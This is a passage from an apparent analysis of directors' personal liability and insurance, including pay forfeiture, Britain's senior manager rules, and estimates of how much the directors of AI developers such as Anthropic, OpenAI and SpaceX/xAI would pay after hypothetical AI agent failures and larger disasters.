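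Publishing policy limits in advance could attract lawsuits. Masulis and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Gillan and Panasian which found that directors' insurance increases the incidence of litigation, because lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. Companies that expect trouble may also buy more cover, which would produce the same pattern. Waiting until after a settlement to disclose who paid avoids most of this problem. This proposal costs the least and would fill the gaps in the record of personal payments, but it takes no money from directors.

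### Pay held back or reclaimed

A company can put its directors' pay at risk without a change in the law. It could hold back 40% of each year's fees for five years, so that after the first five years a director paid $400,000 a year would have $800,000, or two years' pay, at stake. The director would forfeit the withheld fees if a disaster happened. The plaintiffs wouldn't have to collect anything, and insurers already resist covering the return of pay.

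Suppose the company's chance of a disaster each year is 5% if the board supervises it poorly and 3% if it supervises well. After a disaster, an oversight suit settles for $180 million, all within the insurance limits. The table compares full insurance without forfeiture to two versions of the forfeiture rule.

| For each director | Full insurance only | Forfeiture after any disaster | Forfeiture only if supervision was poor |
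|---|---|---|---|
| Payment if the rule applies | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected yearly cost of supervising poorly | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected yearly cost of supervising well | $0 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Yearly gain from supervising well | $0 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

Deterrence depends on the last row, which shows how much the director gains by supervising, rather than on the size of the $800,000 loss. If the director values time at $1,600 an hour, forfeiture after any disaster justifies only ten extra hours of supervision a year. Forfeiture based on fault justifies 25, because a director who supervises well loses nothing. That assumes whoever judges the board is always right. If the verdict is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction, the director's yearly gain from supervising falls to $24,000, which is still more than the $16,000 under forfeiture after any disaster.

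Ten directors would forfeit $8 million between them, which is little compensation next to a $180 million settlement. If the money was never paid out, a director who forfeits $800,000 loses only $480,000 after tax, assuming a 40% tax rate.

The board can't judge its own supervision, so the company would need to name an outside reviewer in advance and define the events that start a review, such as a death or a regulator's fine above a set amount. The reviewer would need access to emails as well as minutes, because otherwise directors would be safest when the worst news was never recorded in the minutes.

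### Investors who insist on personal money

Investors forced WorldCom's directors to pay part of the settlement themselves, but Black and colleagues explain that few other investors can do the same without accepting less for the rest of the class. Even if they succeed, other boards may respond by buying more insurance. Just after the WorldCom and Enron settlements, a 2005 column in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, predicted that directors would probably ask for larger policies with tighter terms. They could do so cheaply, since one index of premiums had fallen 10% in the previous year.

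Investors would have more influence before a disaster than after it. A pension fund that wants directors to have money at stake could vote only for those who accept a forfeiture clause. This would not require any other shareholder to give up part of a settlement.

### Britain's regime for senior bank managers

British regulators can fine or ban individual bankers for poor supervision, under rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, some of them for more than six months, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022.

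In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the bank's main IT supplier. The fine would have been £116,600 without a 30% discount for settling (Scottish Financial Review's *Former TSB boss fined £81,000 over IT meltdown* (2023)).

Failing to take reasonable steps is much easier to prove than bad faith. Such a failure is close to ordinary carelessness, for which a Delaware director protected by an exculpation clause would owe the company nothing. A regulator isn't trying to compensate anyone, so unlike plaintiffs it doesn't have to choose between punishing a manager and collecting the insurance money. Insurance is also less of an obstacle, because the handbook of Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), forbids firms to pay or insure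 the penalties the FCA imposes on their staff.

Abarca's fine was still only 0.17% of the bank's, and it came five years after the failure. He was an executive directly responsible for the system, so his case is weak evidence of how regulators would treat an outside director. One case is also not enough to establish whether the rules have made British banks safer.

The British rules, now a decade old, are expensive to run. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and regulators want to halve the burden while keeping individuals accountable, and that the first changes came in April 2026. The FCA (2026) notes that the government has also proposed cutting the time regulators have to decide on senior manager applications from three months to two.

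### Would good candidates refuse to serve?

Directors' groups often warn that making directors pay a share would discourage people from serving on boards. In a 2014 survey by the American Association of Bank Directors, 24.5% of responding banks said that fear of personal liability had, within five years, led someone to turn down a board seat, resign, or avoid or leave the loan committee. The association represents directors, and a bank was included in that figure if it had even one such case in the five years.

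Masulis and colleagues have better evidence, based on a 1999 federal appeals court ruling that made securities class actions much harder to bring in several western states. They compared companies based there with similar companies elsewhere, over three years before and after the ruling. They scored newly recruited independent directors on ten points, five for experience and five for education and professional background.

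Scores improved at the companies covered by the ruling, but only among new recruits who were not already directors or senior executives of a public company. The ruling did little to attract experienced directors or keep good ones. Making directors pay might therefore put off some promising newcomers. But the ruling changed directors' risk of being sued rather than their risk of having to pay, and directors with strong CVs don't necessarily supervise well.

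The results were more encouraging when a court exposed directors to more lawsuits. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier to challenge the share awards that directors give themselves. Dain Donelson, Elizabeth Tori and Christopher Yust compared Delaware companies with similar ones incorporated elsewhere, and summarise their findings in *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Delaware companies added independent directors to the committees that set pay, and the new members had more qualifications or wider networks. This happened mainly at companies with volatile shares and high research spending, which had the most to fear from the ruling.

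The share prices of those riskier companies also fell when the court announced its decision. The researchers combine this with earlier evidence that weaker liability reduces company value, and suggest that there is a best level of legal risk and that moving away from it in either direction does harm. This would require the law to have been at that level before each change, which seems unlikely. Investors may instead dislike uncertainty about a new rule. Still, the fall is a reason to start with a modest penalty.

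### Caution, hindsight and higher pay

A director who could lose a house over one bad decision might reject risks that shareholders would like the company to take. Black and colleagues accept that too much fear of liability can make a board's decisions worse. A cap of two years' fees answers most of this worry, because it would hurt a typical director of a large company without ruining anyone. The penalty should also depend on whether the board supervised a risk, not whether it took one. Directors may still protect themselves by demanding reports that nobody needs, and Britain's efforts to cut its paperwork suggest that this is a real problem.

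Hindsight is a harder problem. After an explosion, the one accurate warning looks obvious, and the hundreds of false alarms from the same month are easy to forget. Delaware's bad-faith standard protects directors from this bias by excusing nearly all of them. A reviewer could do better by looking at everything the board received at the time, including the false alarms, and by judging directors against duties the company had written down beforehand. Some honest directors would still lose money. That injustice is tolerable if the forfeiture is capped and the rule prevents even a few disasters, but an uncapped share of a settlement is much harder to justify.

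Companies might also raise directors' pay to make up for the risk. Total pay fell at the less risky companies after the 2017 Delaware ruling, but this is a poor test because the ruling concerned pay itself, and cutting pay was an obvious way to avoid the new suits.

Raising directors' fees to offset the risk of forfeiture wouldn't defeat its purpose. In the example, a careful director facing forfeiture after any disaster has an expected cost of $24,000 a year. Adding that to every director's fees would cost the company $240,000 a year, and perhaps somewhat more because people dislike risk. Each director would keep the raise whatever happened but would still lose $800,000 after a disaster, so directors would have as much reason to prevent one as before. A private insurance policy against the forfeiture would remove that reason, so the company should ban such policies.

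## Estimating the personal exposure of an AI company's directors

Directors of the richest AI developers would probably pay nothing towards an oversight settlement while their companies remain solvent. Public filings support much of that estimate, because they show where a company is incorporated, who chooses its board and which suits its shareholders can bring. An American company that sells shares to the public must also explain in general terms how it indemnifies and insures its directors, but it does not have to publish the limits, the exclusions or the insurers' names, so an estimate made without seeing the policies should treat those details as unknown.

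### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a Delaware company, so it may pay its directors' legal costs in an oversight suit but not the settlement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

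That duty adds very little to a director's personal exposure. Under the Delaware Code, outsiders cannot enforce it, so people harmed by an AI system could not sue the directors for neglecting humanity's interests. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to strike the right balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of exculpation and indemnification.

The public purpose could help shareholders in an ordinary oversight suit. A board can hardly deny that AI safety is a central risk when the charter makes it the company's purpose. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing, and plaintiffs would quote them to show that the directors knew about the dangers. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the directors knowingly failed to monitor those dangers, which is much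 harder.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Either way, ordinary shareholders have little power to vote out a director who supervised badly.

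If the trust replaced most of the board after a disaster, the new directors would face no liability for what happened, so shareholders would normally have to ask them to sue before bringing a derivative oversight suit. The new board might agree and sue its predecessors in the company's name. The old directors' coverage could then depend on the wording of any insured-versus-insured exclusion in their policies.

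Anthropic has plenty of money for lawyers. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz. On 18 November, it priced its shares at $83 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared the registration effective (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself was selling about 956 million shares, worth $79.4 billion before fees, and expected the sale to close two days later. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

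Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about four times its cash after the offering, so not all of that cash is spare. The company would need to keep earning and raising money to meet those commitments, and a serious accident could make both difficult.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), shareholders generally dislike this form because it gives more power to the board. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed OpenAI's board since the company restructured in 2025.

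According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC and had not decided when to sell shares. Outsiders cannot see the draft until the company publishes it, which the SEC requires at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. A prospective director could ask to see the draft and the insurance policies much earlier.

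### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, so its board now oversees a frontier AI business as well as rockets. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where an oversight claim would be much harder to bring.

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A plaintiff must overcome that presumption and prove in detail that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. If directors knowingly ignored a series of alarming safety tests but broke no statute, their conduct could be bad faith in Delaware, but in Texas they might win by arguing that ignoring a report is not intentional misconduct.

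Most shareholders may not be able to sue at all. Texas lets a listed company block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set stake of up to 3%. SpaceX valued 3% of its voting shares at about $53 billion when explaining a separate 3% rule for shareholder proposals. If it applies the same percentage to derivative suits, a pension fund with $1 billion of SpaceX shares would hold less than 2% of the required stake. Pension funds led the suits against the directors of Boeing and Meta, and none of them could have sued alone under such a rule.

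SpaceX's bylaws also send disputes with directors to a specialised Texas business court, remove the right to a jury and forbid class actions as far as the law allows. SpaceX concedes that parts of this are untested and that a court may refuse to enforce them. The D&O Diary expects plaintiffs to challenge the restrictions, possibly by arguing that adopting them was itself a breach of duty, so the bylaws may change the form of some suits rather than prevent them.

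A bankruptcy trustee probably would not have to meet an ownership threshold, because a trustee sues on behalf of the company and not as a shareholder. But the Texas presumptions also apply to claims by the company, so the trustee would still have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX, with xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in | Delaware | Delaware | Texas |
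| Who controls the board | A trust elects the majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest | The OpenAI Foundation | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes |
| May the company pay a derivative settlement? | No | No | Check Texas law and the bylaws |
| Stake needed for a derivative suit | Any, if held since the alleged failure | Any, if held since the alleged failure | Possibly 3% |
| What a director still has to find out | Limits, exclusions, separate Side A cover, any captive | The same, and the terms of any offering | The same, and the exact ownership threshold |

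### What insurers will sell to AI developers

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. This is the best-known figure for an AI developer's insurance, but no report has linked it to the company's directors. One of the newspaper's sources put the amount significantly lower, according to Dey's summary of the article for Reuters. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe.

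The article was about claims against the company, such as those from authors who accuse AI developers of using their books without permission. A policy for those claims would not normally pay an oversight settlement. OpenAI's directors' and officers' cover could therefore be larger or smaller than $300 million.

OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money, and had discussed putting it into a captive insurer. The stated purpose was again to pay for AI liabilities, but a company that owns a captive could also use it to insure its directors if it met Delaware's conditions.

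AI developers can already lose far more than these policies would pay. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, five times the disputed OpenAI figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole amount. But the settlement was about 1% of the cash Anthropic had when it filed for its IPO. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) makes a similar comparison for OpenAI, which had raised $60 billion by then.

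Kevin Kalinich, who leads cyber risk work at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers generally don't have enough capacity to cover AI model providers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic has warned investors that a severe AI incident could cause more harm than one insurer, or even the whole industry, has the money or expertise to cover.

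Evidence about directors' insurance itself is thinner. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. That suggests insurers are charging more rather than refusing to sell, though it doesn't show how much cover Anthropic bought. Snape (2026) reports in *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?* that Nelson Kefauver of the insurer Intact Specialty expects the costs of AI litigation to take years to emerge. Insurers are therefore setting prices without knowing what the claims will cost, and could quickly raise prices or add exclusions after the first large loss.

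### A $2 billion loss at a solvent company

A hypothetical Delaware AI developer has $250 million of shared directors' cover and a separate $50 million Side A policy, neither of which has an AI exclusion. Each of its ten directors has $20 million in personal wealth. An AI agent that the company sells to hospitals scrambles billing records across the country. Nobody is hurt, but fines, refunds and lost contracts cost the company $2 billion.

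Investors bring a securities class action, which settles for $100 million, and the insurers pay $30 million in defence costs. That leaves $120 million of shared cover, or $170 million including the Side A policy. The oversight claim survives a motion to dismiss, and the plaintiffs estimate that they have a 25% chance of winning at trial.

A trial would use up another $20 million of cover. A win would then bring in at most $350 million, which is all the remaining insurance plus everything the directors own. Since the plaintiffs have a 75% chance of losing, a trial is worth at most $87.5 million to them, and they should be happy to accept $90 million from the insurers. The directors will press the insurers to agree, since a loss at trial could cost them their savings.

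The directors pay nothing. The $90 million settlement is 4.5% of the company's loss, a larger share than the 1% to 3% that plaintiffs obtained in the Boeing and Meta suits. The settlement could rise to $170 million, or 8.5% of the loss, before any director had to pay.

### A $50 billion loss and an insolvent company

Suppose instead that the agent runs payment systems for banks and malfunctions, causing losses of $50 billion. The customers claim that sum from the company, which cannot pay and goes bankrupt. A trustee takes over the oversight claim and sues the directors for the full amount.

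If the trustee wins, a court could order each of the ten directors to pay $5 billion. But they have only $200 million between them, so they could pay at most 0.4% of the loss. The insurance would cover another 0.6% if all of it were still available. The creditors would have to bear the other 99% or recover it elsewhere.

Even 0.4% is unrealistically high. Directors of an AI company may hold much of their wealth in its shares, which would now be worthless. If $15 million of each director's $20 million was in shares, the trustee could reach only $5 million from each, or $50 million in total, which is 0.1% of the loss. WorldCom's outside directors gave up about 20% of the assets investors could reach. At the same rate, these ten directors would pay $1 million each, which together would cover 0.02% of the loss.

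A director could still be ruined if the company became insolvent, because the $50 million Side A policy might be the only money available for lawyers at first. Directors therefore have reason to fear insolvency, but they would have the same reason if a $5 billion loss bankrupted the company.

On paper, Anthropic could survive a $50 billion loss, since it had well over $100 billion in cash before it sold any shares to the public. The danger would be customers leaving and lenders refusing further loans while it still had to pay for computing power. A smaller developer would not have such large cash reserves.

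### A catastrophe that leaves no court or insurer

Anthropic warns investors in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If such a disaster destroyed the legal system, a director's expected personal payment would be zero, because nobody could bring an oversight suit. Insurers would not pay claims either, and the director's money might be worthless.

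In a less extreme disaster, the courts might survive, but some of the insurers in the tower could fail because a single fault could lead to claims on thousands of policies unrelated to directors. The directors would then lose their insurance when they most needed it, though their personal losses would still be limited to what they owned.

Directors would suffer along with everyone else if civilisation ended, and for most people that is reason enough to try to prevent it. They would have this reason even if they faced no liability, so the threat of a lawsuit does not add to it.

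| | $2 billion loss | $50 billion loss | No courts or insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company solvent? | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance available for the oversight claim | $170 million | At most $300 million | None |
| Directors pay in total | $0 | At most $200 million | $0 |
| Directors' payment as a share of the loss | 0% | At most 0.4% | 0% |

The limit on personal payments can be written as a formula:

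*directors' total payment = the smaller of (what a court can take from them) and (the award − the insurance)*

Directors pay nothing if the insurance covers the whole award. If they have $300 million of insurance and $200 million of personal wealth, their payment stops rising when the award reaches $500 million. They therefore have no more at stake in court if their company could cause a $500 billion disaster than if it could cause a $500 million one. A safety measure that reduced the damage from the worst accident from $500 billion to $5 billion, without changing the chance of an accident, would save them nothing.

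### Why removing the insurance would not solve this

Banning directors' insurance would make the people responsible pay, but it would not fully deter them from causing harm that exceeds their assets. Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for will treat the harm as if it were only as large as their assets. They take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity, even if they have no insurance.

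Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could buy a precaution that would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $250 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying at any price below that. The disaster would bankrupt the company. Each director has $15 million in its shares and $5 million in other savings.

A fully insured director would lose only their shares in a disaster, and a precaution that halved the chance of disaster would save the director $75,000 on average. But the company pays for the precaution, which lowers the value of the shares. If the precaution cost $100 million, the director's holding would fall by $75,000, so a director who thought only about money would reject it at any higher price.

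If the director had no insurance and a court would always take their other $5 million after a disaster, the precaution would save them another $25,000 on average, so they would support spending up to $133 million. Shavell found that people with limited assets take more care if they are liable only when at fault, because taking care then removes their liability altogether. Under that rule, a director who bought the precaution would keep the $5 million even after a disaster, which raises the limit to $167 million.

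| Rule | Most a director would support spending ($50 billion disaster) | Same rule, $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | $100 million | $100 million |
| No insurance, liable after any disaster | $133 million | $133 million |
| No insurance, liable only if at fault | $167 million | $167 million |
| What the precaution is worth to everyone | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

Removing the insurance helps somewhat, because a director who would reject a $120 million precaution with full insurance would approve it without insurance. But the remaining gap is larger than the improvement, and it grows with the size of the disaster. These figures also overstate the deterrent effect of liability, because they assume that plaintiffs always win and can easily collect the director's savings. A real oversight claim requires bad faith, so a director could avoid liability by making some effort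 to monitor the risk, without buying the precaution.

The company has the same problem as its directors. Its shareholders can lose only the $20 billion they have invested, so they would not want to spend more than $100 million on the precaution either.

Banning insurance would also remove the party with the most money at stake in the lawsuit. In a disaster, the insurers could lose $300 million, while the ten directors together could lose $50 million in savings that plaintiffs can reach. If insurers could tell which precautions worked, they would have six times as much financial reason as the directors to insist on them. In practice insurers hardly monitor companies, but a ban would remove the possibility that they start, and would increase the directors' personal risk by a fairly small amount.

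### Whether AI exclusions bring the personal risk back

Insurers might end directors' protection without any new law. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis of business liability policies by the think tank CSIS, insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when those policies come up for renewal. If the same happens to directors' insurance and the remaining cover is too small, directors would again have to pay out of their own pockets.

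This argument has force. If every directors' policy excluded AI in the example of the $2 billion loss, the company still couldn't pay the oversight settlement, so the only money left would be the directors' own $200 million. With a 25% chance of winning, a trial would be worth $50 million to the plaintiffs, who might reasonably demand $5 million from each director. That is a quarter of each director's wealth, whereas without the exclusion the directors would personally pay nothing.

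A rich developer could prevent that by putting $1 billion into a captive insurer to cover its directors. That would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's cash, which is about $210 billion after its offering. A developer could also pay a high price for a separate Side A policy with no AI exclusion. Good candidates can refuse to join the board until the company has done one or the other.

The scarcity of AI insurance may not last either. Semafor compares AI insurance to cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lacked historical data and suffered large losses. They responded by raising premiums, narrowing coverage and building better models of the risk, and most stayed in the market.

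The argument is much stronger for a small developer with $50 million in the bank. It can't fund a useful captive insurer, and it has little bargaining power over exclusions. Its directors might be personally exposed to an ordinary oversight claim, and might even have to pay their own lawyers if the company failed. They would also have the least to lose from a very large disaster, because even a small one would make their company insolvent.

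A company's cash protects its directors only while the company has it. Money already in a captive insurer should go to the people it insures before the parent company's creditors, though creditors might contest that. But a bankrupt parent cannot add to that money or advance legal fees. An AI exclusion may cost a director nothing in a good year, but it could matter a great deal after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company. Even after such a disaster, the director could pay no more than their own wealth.

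### Liability for a share-offering prospectus

A director of an AI company that sells shares to the public also risks a section 11 claim over misleading statements in the registration statement, the kind of claim that WorldCom's directors settled. The D&O Diary notes that plaintiffs generally don't have to prove that investors relied on the statement or that anyone meant to deceive them, so these suits survive motions to dismiss more often than other securities claims.

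Investors can recover at most the offering price of their shares. Anthropic and its selling shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83, so the ceiling is about $81 billion, excluding any extra shares sold to the banks that handled the offering. If the price fell to $58 because of a misleading statement, the damages could reach $24.5 billion. A $300 million insurance programme would cover about 1% of that. SpaceX's offering in June was of similar size, at about $75 billion.

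The company shields its directors from most of this risk because investors can more easily collect from it. It is liable for the same statements and, unlike a director, cannot defend itself by proving that it took care. Investors who can collect $24.5 billion from Anthropic do not need to pursue an outside director for $20 million. A 1995 federal law also limits the liability of outside directors who did not know about the false statement to their own share of the blame. Directors are therefore most exposed when a company misleads investors and then runs out of money.

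Anthropic's warnings make it difficult to argue that it hid the general danger of AI. A plaintiff would need to identify a specific statement that was false or incomplete when the registration took effect on 18 November. For example, a company might warn that its models could one day show a dangerous behaviour when its own tests had already found it. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook partly because the company had presented the misuse of users' data as a possibility after it had already happened.

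A long list of risks is therefore useful to directors only if it is up to date. Before signing, they should compare the risk section with the latest test results and incident reports, and keep a record of having done so. That record would help them prove reasonable care and defend against an oversight claim. They should check the insurance at the same time. A broker quoted in *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026) advises companies to review their cover well before the offering.

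SpaceX's ban on class actions could reduce this risk considerably, if courts enforce it. An investor who lost $5,000 would be unlikely to hire a lawyer to sue alone. A large pension fund might, and several funds with losses in the hundreds of millions could each bring a separate case. The directors would then face fewer plaintiffs, though those plaintiffs would be richer and more determined to pursue their claims.

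### Where a director could still lose money

The remaining risks are below, starting with the most realistic.

1. The director's own shares could fall. This needs no lawsuit and no finding of fault, and directors' insurance does not cover it. A director with $5 million of Anthropic shares would lose $2.5 million if the price halved, more than the $2.1 million that WorldCom's outside directors paid on average. But the same shares reward a director for releasing a profitable model early, and the loss stops when they are worth nothing. The founders may also feel it less than their holdings suggest, since ABC News reports that they have committed to donate 80% of their wealth.

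2. Investors could sue over the prospectus of a company that has since become insolvent. The plaintiffs do not have to prove bad faith, and the damages can exceed any insurance. The risk fades with time, because investors must normally sue within three years of the offering.

3. The company could become insolvent without any claim over a prospectus. Directors might then have to pay their own lawyers, and a trustee who took over an oversight claim might demand personal money. This ranks lower because the trustee has to prove bad faith, and a good Side A policy would cover most of the cost.

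4. A regulator could fine a director. The SEC normally makes people who settle with it promise not to claim a penalty from their insurer or their company, so the money really is their own. But it seldom pursues outside directors for poor supervision, and the United States has no equivalent of Britain's rules for senior bank managers that covers AI companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI provides for penalties against the developer, not its directors.

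5. Prosecutors could charge a director with a crime. A conviction would be far worse than any settlement, and no policy can cover a prison sentence. But prosecutors usually have to prove what the individual knew and intended, which is very difficult for someone who attends a handful of meetings a year. Food law is stricter. Blue Bell's former president pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the contaminated ice cream and agreed to pay a $100,000 fine, but he was an executive, and American law has no similar offence for people who run AI companies.
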